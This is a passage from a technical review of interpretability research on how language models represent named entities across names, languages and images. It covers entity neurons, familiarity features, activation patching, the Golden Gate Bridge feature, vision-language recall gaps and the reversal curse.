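In the four models from other developers, altered names led to the same top neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts, and the top neurons were spread over more layers. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of facts about the control entity. The evidence was also weaker in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model in the same family.

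Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the gap, but redundancy might also explain it. Hochman and colleagues found a second sufficient set of layers for most facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and a model with several routes to a fact would lose little if one neuron were suppressed. These models might also represent Obama with a group of neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss. The results therefore support the claim that one model has entity cells for many famous entities, but they don't establish how common such cells are in other models.

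### Recognising an entity without identifying it

Suppressing a neuron might indirectly stop a model from retrieving anything about Obama by making his name seem unfamiliar. Models also represent whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found sparse autoencoder features that carry this information in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and reproduced the finding in Llama 3.1 8B.

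They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known and 10% of unknown entities would score 0.8. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that it had to work for all four.

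In Gemma 2 2B, the feature for known entities was active on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and the film title "12 Angry Men". The feature for unknown entities was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". An entity cell is supposed to identify a specific entity. The feature for known entities shows that the model recognises a name, but it can't indicate which entity a sentence is about because it is active for both LeBron James and San Francisco.

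When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the feature for unknown entities, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost every question about unknown entities, and it also refused to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the feature for known entities made it give a made-up birth date for Wilson Brown, although on average this only slightly reduced refusals. Raising the unknown feature also made the attention heads that extract facts attend less to a name, while raising the known feature made them attend more. The changes to the activations were large, about twice the length of the activation vector, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama.

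Recognition alone can't explain the injection results for Qwen2.5-7B. Another entity's neuron should signal a familiar name just as well, but it restored only 1.8% of the answers. The suppression results are harder to interpret because a neuron could both identify Obama and help mark his name as familiar, and Yona and colleagues did not separate these effects.

A model that recognises an entity under one name but not another may answer a question that uses the first name and refuse or guess when the question uses the second, even though it has learned only one set of facts about that entity. Even a small change to a name can affect recognition. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown entities.

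### Moving an entity into another question

Researchers can also move all the activations at a name instead of looking for the neuron that matters most. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general framework for this. For example, to trace how a model identifies who or what a name refers to, researchers can insert the activations at the name into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe an entity. This identification happens gradually in the early layers, so an entity cell in layer 2 could be an early step.

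Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether the activations at an entity's name in one question can replace those at another entity's name in a question about a different relation. For example, they could record the activations at "France" in a prompt about its language and insert them at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan is". If the activations represent France in a reusable way, the model should answer "Paris". They ran the test on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using activations from layers 0 to 14 of 32, and compared the model's answer with the one it gives when the prompt itself names the inserted entity. The answers matched in 92.4% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the relation and the order of the words in the prompt.

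These figures cover only facts the model already gets right, and they are based on only the first token of the answer. Some of the agreement may also result from the experiment's design. Before the first layer, the activations at a name depend almost entirely on its tokens, so replacing them there is close to typing a different name. Swaps in later layers are a harder test of whether the representation is reusable, because by then the model has processed the name in the context of a particular question.

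The activations at a city's name have to support answers about its country, language, continent and time zone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, asked whether these attributes can be changed separately. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B completes "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace part of the activations at "Paris" with the corresponding part from "Tokyo is a large city". If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change to "Asia". If it encodes nothing else, the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark's score is the average of two rates:

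score = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is how often the intended attribute changes to the other entity's, and Iso is how often the remaining attributes stay the same.

Replacing all the activations at the name scored about 40%. Even a perfect swap of the whole entity would score only about 50%, so the low score doesn't mean the swap failed. A perfect swap would change every attribute, giving a Cause (the rate at which the intended attribute changes) of 100% and an Iso (the rate at which the others are preserved) of about 0. An intervention that did nothing would also score about 50%, with the two rates reversed. The best method scored 60% on entities it had not seen in training and 66% on new prompts. It searches for directions that change one attribute and is also trained to leave the others unchanged. On unseen cities, it changed the intended attribute 57% of the time and preserved the others 90%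 of the time.

How well this works depends on the attributes. A city's language and continent could be separated, but its country and language could not, and neither could its latitude and longitude. Separation also improved in deeper layers. For the country attribute, the share of other attributes that stayed unchanged rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

Huang and colleagues could put the model in a state where it represented Paris as being in Asia but its people as still speaking French. The state was artificial, but it shows that some attributes in the middle layers can change separately, so an error in one need not affect the rest. This complicates the idea that a single representation would keep a model's facts about an entity consistent.

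### How much of the change carries over

A swap can produce the right answer without having the same effect as changing the name. For example, it might make "Paris" only just the most likely answer, or raise the probability of everything French. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the effect carries over from one question to another. The researchers replaced the entity in one question and recorded how the activations changed. They then added that change to the activations for a different question that still named the original entity, and compared the effect with that of replacing the name there too.

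One of their examples replaces the software SLIB with JDeveloper. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle Corporation, and its programming language is Java. For the question about the developer, the researchers measure how much the replacement raises the log-probability of "Oracle Corporation" relative to "Java". For the question about the language they measure the reverse, "Java" relative to "Oracle Corporation". If the two changes are *c₁* and *c₂*, then

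relation-selective part = (c₁ + c₂) / 2

shared part = (c₁ − c₂) / 2

The shared part is a shift towards the same answer in both questions. The relation-selective part is how far the answer to each question shifts towards the correct answer for that question. The next table uses invented numbers.

| | Effect of changing the name | Effect of the transferred change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer question: Oracle relative to Java | +5 | +3 |
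| Language question: Java relative to Oracle | −3 | −3 |
| Shared part | 4 | 3 |
| Relation-selective part | 1 | 0 |

Changing the name makes "Oracle Corporation" more likely in both questions, by 5 in the one about the developer and by 3 in the one about the programming language. The transferred change makes it more likely by 3 in both. It is therefore wrong by 2 and 0, or 1 on average, while a prediction of no change would be wrong by 4 on average, so it removes 75% of the error. But it doesn't reproduce any of the relation-selective part, which is the larger increase in the developer question. It makes the model more likely to mention something connected with JDeveloper, whichever question it is given.

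Chen and colleagues recorded changes in questions about the other relation and transferred them halfway through the network. In their first set of 140 questions, the transfer removed 45% of the error in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 49% in Llama 3.2 1B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B. The Qwen and Llama results beat two controls. One transferred the change for a different replacement, and the other added the change in the source question's output scores without passing it through the rest of the network's computation on the target question.

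Gemma's low figure depended on the original input format, which left out a special token that Gemma normally receives at the start of every text. When the researchers restored the token, the transfer removed 58% to 68% of the error across three sets of questions and beat every comparison. The token also made the effects of changing the name larger, so the percentages with and without it are not strictly comparable. But someone who tested only the original format might have concluded that Gemma lacks a representation that other models have.

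The relation-selective part transferred much less reliably. In the small Llama model, the transfer removed 49% of the overall error but increased the relation-selective error by 11%. In the small Qwen model, it reduced the relation-selective error by 9%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B both passed a test for relation-selective transfer on one new set of questions, but only Llama 3.1 8B passed on the next. For the small models in the original format, the transfer mostly produced a general shift towards answers connected with the new entity.

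These percentages are much lower than the 92% to 97% that Wang and Xu report, but Wang and Xu count how often the model gives the same answer, whereas Chen and colleagues measure how closely the size of the effect matches. The models and layers also differ. At the input, a variant of Chen and colleagues' transfer removed 100% of the error by construction, because adding the change there is equivalent to typing the new name. By the middle of the network, it removed 46% to 70%, depending on the model.

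Their measure is also limited because it scores exact answer strings from a dataset, which typically had a combined probability of less than one in ten thousand in the small models. When they let the models write freely, the transfer produced the answer the model would have given for the new name on only 5% to 23% of questions. The questions were all in English, and the name was the same in the source and the target, as it was in Wang and Xu's swaps. A transfer from "Obama" to a question about "the 44th president" would test more directly whether a model treats the two as the same man.

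A further experiment does suggest that the questions draw on something common. Chen and colleagues recorded the change using prompts that ask about no particular relation, such as "Tell me about X.", and added that same change to both questions about a replacement. Any movement towards each question's own answer must then come from how the model processes the change when answering that question. The relation-selective error fell in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and it fell more than with random changes of the same size or with the change for a different replacement. All six models passed this test, including the small ones. Geva and colleagues' account predicts this result, since it holds that later layers extract whatever the question asks for from the same activations.

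## The Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures

Most of the names in the experiments so far were in English, so shared spelling may explain part of the similarity between them. Shared spelling can't explain a similarity between "Obama" and "奥巴马", and a photograph of Obama usually contains no letters. If the same internal state appears in all these cases, it has to depend on something other than how his name is written.

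### A feature for one bridge

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that some neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, responded to a photograph of a particular person, a drawing of that person and an image of their written name. These neurons resemble the one for Halle Berry. But CLIP only scores how well a caption fits an image, so the work couldn't show whether such a neuron gives a model access to facts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model that accepts images as well as text. Newer models have long since replaced both, but the Golden Gate Bridge from the second study is still a standard example.

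Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. In the largest dictionary, one feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

To check how specific the feature was, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 of its activations and had Claude 3 Opus score the text around each, from 0 if the text was unrelated to the bridge to 3 if the feature cleanly identified it. Strong activations scored high, but weak ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the text is usually not about the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues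 argue that the strongest activations most affect the model's behaviour. Even so, anyone who wants to use the feature to detect the bridge has to choose a threshold.

A specific feature could still miss many references to the bridge. This is harder to measure, and Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in all six languages. These are easy cases, since the opening sentence explains what the bridge is and where it stands. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge. The autoencoder had learned from text alone, so it could not have learned to link text and pictures, and the model itself must have used a similar direction for both.

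Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature's activation at ten times the highest value they had observed, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also reported in a public announcement that the model's replies focused on the bridge when researchers turned the feature up. Later layers evidently respond to this direction, but results at such an extreme value are weak evidence of what the feature does at normal strength. To test causal consistency, researchers could ablate the feature and ask when the bridge opened in English, in Japanese and with a photograph. If the model depends on the feature, all three answers should get worse.

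As the dictionaries grew, a single feature for San Francisco split into two and then into eleven. Some entities had no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others through combinations of features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

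The features also rarely corresponded to single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. This is another reason to expect a search for entity cells to miss some entities.

### Averaging a concept over five languages

A feature active in several languages shows that the activations have something in common, but the model might still rely on parts specific to each language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can use what the languages share. The prompts gave five example translations and then a word to translate.

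In a first experiment on Llama 2 7B, they took a prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian, and copied the activations at its last token into a prompt that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. The result depended on the layer:

- Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered with the Italian word for "lemon".
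- In later layers, it answered with the Italian word for "book".

The model had apparently settled on the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The model could represent the concept independently of any language and then express it in the output language. Or it could have a German version of "book" and a separate procedure for each pair of languages. The main experiment was designed to distinguish them:

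1. Take prompts that translate the word for "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each into a different language.
2. Record the activations at the last token of that word, and average them over the five prompts at each layer.
3. Insert the averages at the last token of the French word for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a chosen layer and all later ones.
4. Measure the probability of the Chinese word for "book".

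If the activations *z* consist of a part for the concept and a part for the language, averaging leaves the concept intact:

(1/5) Σ (z_book + z_language i) = z_book + (1/5) Σ z_language i

In an invented example, each word is represented by two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the language. German "Buch" is (1, 3) and Spanish "libro" is (1, −3), while the words for "lemon" are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The averages are (1, 0) for "book" and (−1, 0) for "lemon", so the model can still tell them apart. If Spanish instead used the opposite sign for the concept, "libro" would be (−1, −3) and "limón" would be (1, −3). Both averages would then be (0, 0), and the model could not tell a book from a lemon. A sharp fall in the probability of the Chinese word for "book" would therefore have been evidence against a shared concept.

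The probability was higher than with activations from a single prompt, as long as the insertion began no later than layer 15. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no improvement, so the gain doesn't come simply from averaging out noise.

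One of the five source words was Chinese, the language of the answer, which might explain part of the gain. But that can't explain why inserting activations from a single German-to-Italian prompt also worked. In another test, the model wrote English definitions from averages that included no English word. These scored at least about as high on an automatic measure of similarity to dictionary definitions as the ones it wrote when the prompt contained the word itself.

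These results show that a model can use activations from different languages interchangeably, though separate components for German and Spanish could still produce those activations. The experiments used simple everyday words. There is less evidence for named entities, although Yona and colleagues found the same neuron when they started from the names for Paris in several languages.

Even with a shared concept, a model can answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Dumas and colleagues compare their findings with those of Fierro and colleagues (2025), who found that large parts of factual recall in multilingual models don't depend on the language. Fierro and colleagues also found that the content of the answer enters before its language, the opposite order from the translation experiment. A model that works in this order could retrieve the right town and then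 fail to produce its name in the language of the question. Recall could also fail at the start. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy rises with how often a name occurs in the training data, so a name in a less common script may be less likely to trigger facts the model learned from English text.

### Facts a model can reach by name but not by picture

Pictures let researchers separate a failure to recognise an entity from a failure to recall facts about it. A vision-language model typically has an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, that turns a picture into a series of vectors. The language model then processes these vectors much as it processes text tokens.

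In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built PopVQA, a dataset with 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They first asked each model to name what a picture showed, and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked for the same facts in two ways, once using the entity's name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once using its picture ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

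Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Too Late to Recall*, asking each of 14 models 1,000 questions about entities it had recognised. Eleven of the models did worse with pictures. The table shows a selection of results from both experiments.

| Model | Experiment | Correct by name | Correct by picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cohen and colleagues | 45.3% | 27.6% |
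| LLaVA-1.6-34B | Cohen and colleagues | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | Cohen and colleagues | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Venhoff and colleagues | 41% | 23% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Venhoff and colleagues | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Venhoff and colleagues | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Venhoff and colleagues | 49% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Venhoff and colleagues | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Venhoff and colleagues | 77% | 73% |

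A difference of two points on 1,000 questions, as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could be due to chance. When developers had built a vision-language model on an existing language model, Venhoff and colleagues took the figure for named entities from that original model, so some of the gap may reflect facts lost during later training on images. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same model both questions, and still found a drop of almost 18 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

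Both groups looked for the cause in the timing of recognition. Cohen and colleagues ran a model on two pictures and, at one layer, copied the activations at all image positions from the first run into the second. When they did this before about layer 20, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the entity in the first picture. From then on it named the entity in the second, because the information about its identity had already moved to later positions. In two related models the change came at layers 17 and 24. All three models have 32 layers, so little of the network remained for recalling a fact. These layers are upper limits on when recognition happens, because the models may have recognised the entity before the information moved. Cohen and colleagues also noticed that when they asked a model for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, it often named the person in the picture instead, as if it had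 got no further than recognition.

Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributed to correct answers. When the entity was named, the early feed-forward blocks at the name mattered in every language model they tested, as in Geva and colleagues' account. When it was shown in a picture, these early contributions were missing in the three LLaVA models but present in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two models in this part of the study with little or no gap. Probes for what a picture showed followed the same pattern, doing poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and well throughout the other two, but they identified kinds of object, not particular people or places.

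To test this explanation, Venhoff and colleagues selected, for each LLaVA model, 100 questions that it had answered incorrectly and its original language model had answered correctly. They recorded the outputs of the language model's early feed-forward blocks as it read the entity's name, then inserted them into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture. This corrected an average of 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at a random position. The missing early steps therefore explain only part of the gap.

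This delay explains how a model can have a shared representation of an entity and still have unequal access to facts about it. Suppose that layers 4 to 8 of a model add the opening year, 1937, when they receive a state that identifies the Golden Gate Bridge. The written name produces that state by layer 3, so these layers add the year. A photograph doesn't produce it until layer 15, after they have run. A sparse autoencoder at layer 16 would find the same bridge feature active in both cases, but the model would have added the year only for the name. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, so their finding is compatible with such a difference. Yona and colleagues found nearly all of their candidate entity cells for Qwen2.5-7B in layers 0 to 5, and a picture that the model recognises only in later layers would not activate cells like these. Qwen2.5-VL-7B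 is built on that model, so researchers could test whether a photograph of Obama activates the neuron that responds to his name.

If late recognition is the problem, letting the model write down what it sees should help, because the name then passes through all the layers as text. When Venhoff and colleagues had the models reason in writing before answering, Pixtral-Large's accuracy with pictures rose from 56% to 71%, almost matching the 72% that its language model achieved in the same way. But LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) points out that a model that depends on this step may fail to recall facts about anything in the picture that it hasn't put into words.

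Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this kind of failure occurs. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, they tested four models on 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about plants and animals. They counted an entity as recognised if the model said yes to its name and no to three wrong names. If the model then got a factual question wrong, they asked again with the same picture but with the name in the question. In 14.4% to 21.0% of cases on PopVQA, the model recognised the entity, answered wrongly, and then answered correctly once the question included the name. The best model answered only 34.9% correctly from the picture alone. So at least 29% of the facts that each model could produce about entities it recognised, or 14.4 / (14.4 + 34.9), came out only when the question contained the name.

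The recognition test is lenient, because agreeing with a name is easier than coming up with it, and Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass with only a coarse idea of what it sees. Models also lacked the fact more often than they failed to retrieve a fact they knew. In about 37% of PopVQA cases, the model recognised the entity but got the fact wrong even when the question named the entity.

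Newer and larger models still do worse with pictures than with names when the subjects are less familiar. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,090 culture-specific things, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 67.7 out of 100 on encyclopedic questions that named the thing and 40.2 on questions that showed a picture of it. Unlike the results above, these include failures to recognize what is pictured, and they concern kinds of thing instead of single entities. In *Tanawpamana*, De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) tested seven models on single entities. They gave each model either the name or a photograph of each of 499 heritage sites in the Philippines and asked which part of the country it was in. The models did worse with photographs, but this comparison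 also includes failures of recognition.

Nikandrou and colleagues also altered models so that they named a thing correctly from its picture. This usually worked, but it did little to help the models answer encyclopedic questions about the same picture. A model can therefore learn to connect a picture with a name without connecting the picture to the facts the model already associates with that name.

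### About the bridge or only about words

A sceptic could accept all of these experiments and still deny that any state in a language model is about the real bridge. The best-known argument for this comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their thought experiment about a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. It can send a sensible message about coconuts, but it has never come across one. Applied to the bridge, the argument goes as follows:

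1. To represent the bridge, a system needs some way of connecting its words or internal states to the bridge itself, for example through perception or action.
2. A model trained only on text has access only to words and the patterns among them.
3. Such a model therefore represents words, and not the bridge.

The main objection is that the first premise is too strong. Rhee (2026) notes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that people can refer to Napoleon or to black holes without perceiving them, because they have learned the words from others. The second premise also fails for models that accept pictures, since the pixels in a photograph depend on the bridge itself, whatever people call it.

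Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops this objection into a positive argument, based on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names:

1. A name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, provided that each later speaker takes it over from earlier ones in the right way.
2. The text that a model learns from contains many uses of names that belong to such chains.
3. Training passes these uses on to the model in a way that preserves what the names refer to.
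4. When the model produces "Golden Gate Bridge", the name therefore refers to the bridge.

The third premise is difficult because taking over a name seems to require an intention to use it as others do, and Koch assumes that current models have no mental states like ours. Koch answers that reference doesn't require any intention that a model couldn't supply. Rhee accepts that such chains can connect a model's words to the world, but objects that they don't explain how the model's internal organisation uses the connection. On Koch's account, "Golden Gate Bridge" and "金門大橋" can refer to the same bridge even if a model processes them through separate components, so successful reference isn't evidence that the two names share a single representation.

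Williams examines an argument that does concern internal states:

1. An internal structure represents part of the world if the relations within it match relations in that part of the world, and if the system succeeds at its tasks because of the match.
2. Language models contain structures whose relations match relations in the world.
3. If these matches explain why the models succeed, the models represent the world and not only words.

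The bridge feature is part of such a structure. The features closest to it in direction include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. Williams's main worry is that matches of this kind are easy to find and may be a by-product. People who write about the bridge often mention Alcatraz too, so the arrangement of the features may match how words occur together, which partly matches geography. The model's success might then depend only on the match with word co-occurrence.

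To decide between these explanations, Williams proposes changing a model's activations to match either the world or the word statistics more closely, and comparing how each change affects the model's success. This requires cases where the world and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

The test also requires deciding what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word but no longer the right answer. Williams argues that training a model to predict the next word rewards likely text, while later training on human ratings can reward true answers, so the right standard depends on the model's training.

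Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. When they shifted a model's activations for a city away from the values a probe associated with the city's real coordinates, the model got worse at naming the city's country. But as Williams points out, they didn't compare this with the effect of disrupting a match with word statistics. Williams also thinks that, because the models had learned only from text prediction, the researchers should have measured success by how likely the answers were as text, not by whether they were true.

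Rhee summarises a fourth position, held by Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has been selected for doing so. At high activations, the bridge feature is a good sign that the text or picture concerns the bridge, so it carries information about the bridge. The experiments studied the finished model, so they don't show whether training selected the feature for carrying this information or only because it helped to predict words.

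## Mary Stone's husband: the same entity as subject and as answer

In the experiments so far, the prompt usually named the entity, described it or showed a picture of it. An entity can also be the answer. When a model completes "Tom Smith's wife is", it reads Tom Smith's name and has to produce Mary Stone's. Someone who knows this fact can also name Mary Stone's husband, and a database can look it up by either name. A language model can name both spouses from a single stored fact only if the Mary Stone it predicts as an answer is connected to the Mary Stone it reads as a subject.

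### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models once failed this test almost completely. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each paraphrased 30 times in the same order. On new questions, the model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts whose training sentences put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the original order and 0.0% in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The training data also contained other facts in both orders, so the model had examples of how such statements reverse.

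The failure affects only facts that a model learned during training. If the prompt states that A is B, GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce a valid reversal, so a proper test uses the inverse relation, such as "husband" for "wife".

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it couldn't name him. The researchers suspect that the training data rarely mentions the parent first, but they couldn't check this.

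More recent models do much better on real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the entity the source text mentions second, and a reverse question asks for the one it mentions first. The comparison includes only facts that a model could reproduce in their original context. When GPT-5 had to reply immediately, it correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

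When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but can't always recall it. There is another possible explanation. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can recall the fact in its original direction, from the band to the club, and check whether it matches the question.

Well-known facts often appear on the web in both orders, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one. When researchers control the training data, the old result returns. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on invented facts in one order, and it scored close to 0% when tested in the other.

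### Two suspected faults

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that the reversal curse comes from how models represent entities. When a model reads a name, its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of the person. Before it writes a name, its upper layers form a representation of that person. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" therefore connects Tom Smith as a subject with Mary Stone as an answer. This may not affect how the model completes "Mary Stone's husband is", where Mary Stone is the subject. Wang and Sun call this fault inconsistency.

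The other suspected fault, which they call entanglement, is that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about others with similar names. Let *a* be the representation of Mary Stone and *b* that of another woman, Mary Reed. Both are outputs of the same feed-forward block, in which each neuron multiplies its output vector vᵢ by its activation:

a = Σ αᵢvᵢ  b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

Here αᵢ is the neuron's activation for "Mary Stone" and βᵢ its activation for "Mary Reed". Training can't change *a* and *b* directly. It changes the output vectors, and each of these may contribute to both women's representations. If *L* is the model's error, then

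∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b

A training step subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η, from each vᵢ. To get the resulting change in *a*, multiply the change in each vᵢ by αᵢ and add them up:

Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term reduces the error on Mary Stone. The second comes from Mary Reed, and its size depends on α·β, the overlap between the two sets of activations. The equation for Δb is the same with the roles swapped.

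Suppose that the block has three neurons, which respond to "Mary", "Stone" and "Reed", and that each representation is a single number. The gradients are ∂L/∂a = −1 and ∂L/∂b = 2, so *a* should rise and *b* should fall to reduce the error. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Neuron | α (Mary Stone) | β (Mary Reed) | Gradient | Change in vᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1 | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −0.1 |
| "Stone" | 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |
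| "Reed" | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 |

Mary Stone's representation changes by −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so the model learns nothing about her from this step. Without the shared neuron's overlap term, her representation would have risen by 0.2. Mary Reed's representation falls by 0.3 instead of 0.4. If the step had included only a text about Mary Reed, ∂L/∂a would have been 0 and Mary Stone's representation would have fallen by 0.2, even though the text didn't mention her.

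The derivation leaves out the residual stream and treats the activations as fixed during the step. The overlap can also help when two entities need the same change. The equation therefore shows that similar names can interfere with each other, but experiments are needed to measure how much this matters for reversal.

### Training with and without names

Wang and Sun first trained small models from scratch on invented facts, using a separate trainable embedding vector for each entity and relation instead of names. For one group of entities, they included every fact in both directions in the training data so that the models could learn that relations such as "wife" and "husband" are inverses. For a second group, they included only one direction and tested the models on the other.

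They scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the correct entity is the model's top answer, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Models with 1 to 18 layers averaged between 0.81 and 0.98. These are each model's best scores at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic, but guessing among thousands of entities would score close to 0.

The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. Models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, now answered 0.0% of the reverse questions correctly, regardless of depth.

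To make an entity's representation consistent across the two roles, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation instead of a token. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module takes the vectors for "Tom Smith" and "wife" and predicts another vector. Training moves this prediction towards the recognition module's vector for "Mary Stone" and away from its vectors for other entities. The vector predicted when Mary Stone is the answer is therefore trained to match the one used when she is the subject.

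With this design, the models could reverse facts, but less well as they became deeper. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun expected this decline because interference should build up from layer to layer. The scores also fell as more entities shared each part of a name. When 20 entities shared each part instead of 10, some of the deeper models scored close to zero.

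Deeper models could also do worse for unrelated reasons, so the researchers tried to remove the interference. They replaced part of the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Two names then rarely activate the same units, which keeps α·β small. The memory layer improved the scores a lot, while widening the ordinary layers to almost the same number of weights helped only a little, which is good evidence that overlap was the problem. But a memory layer did not help a model that still predicted tokens, so removing interference was useful only once the entity had a consistent representation in both roles.

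Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution depends on information they built into the models. They had to specify where the entity representations are, and the design makes those representations consistent only between the roles of subject and answer. The memory layer also relies on every entity having exactly one name, and Wang and Sun expect it to hinder learning when an entity has several. Such a model might connect Mary Stone as a subject with Mary Stone as an answer but still treat "Obama" and "奥巴马" as two people.

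### The training objective as a rival explanation

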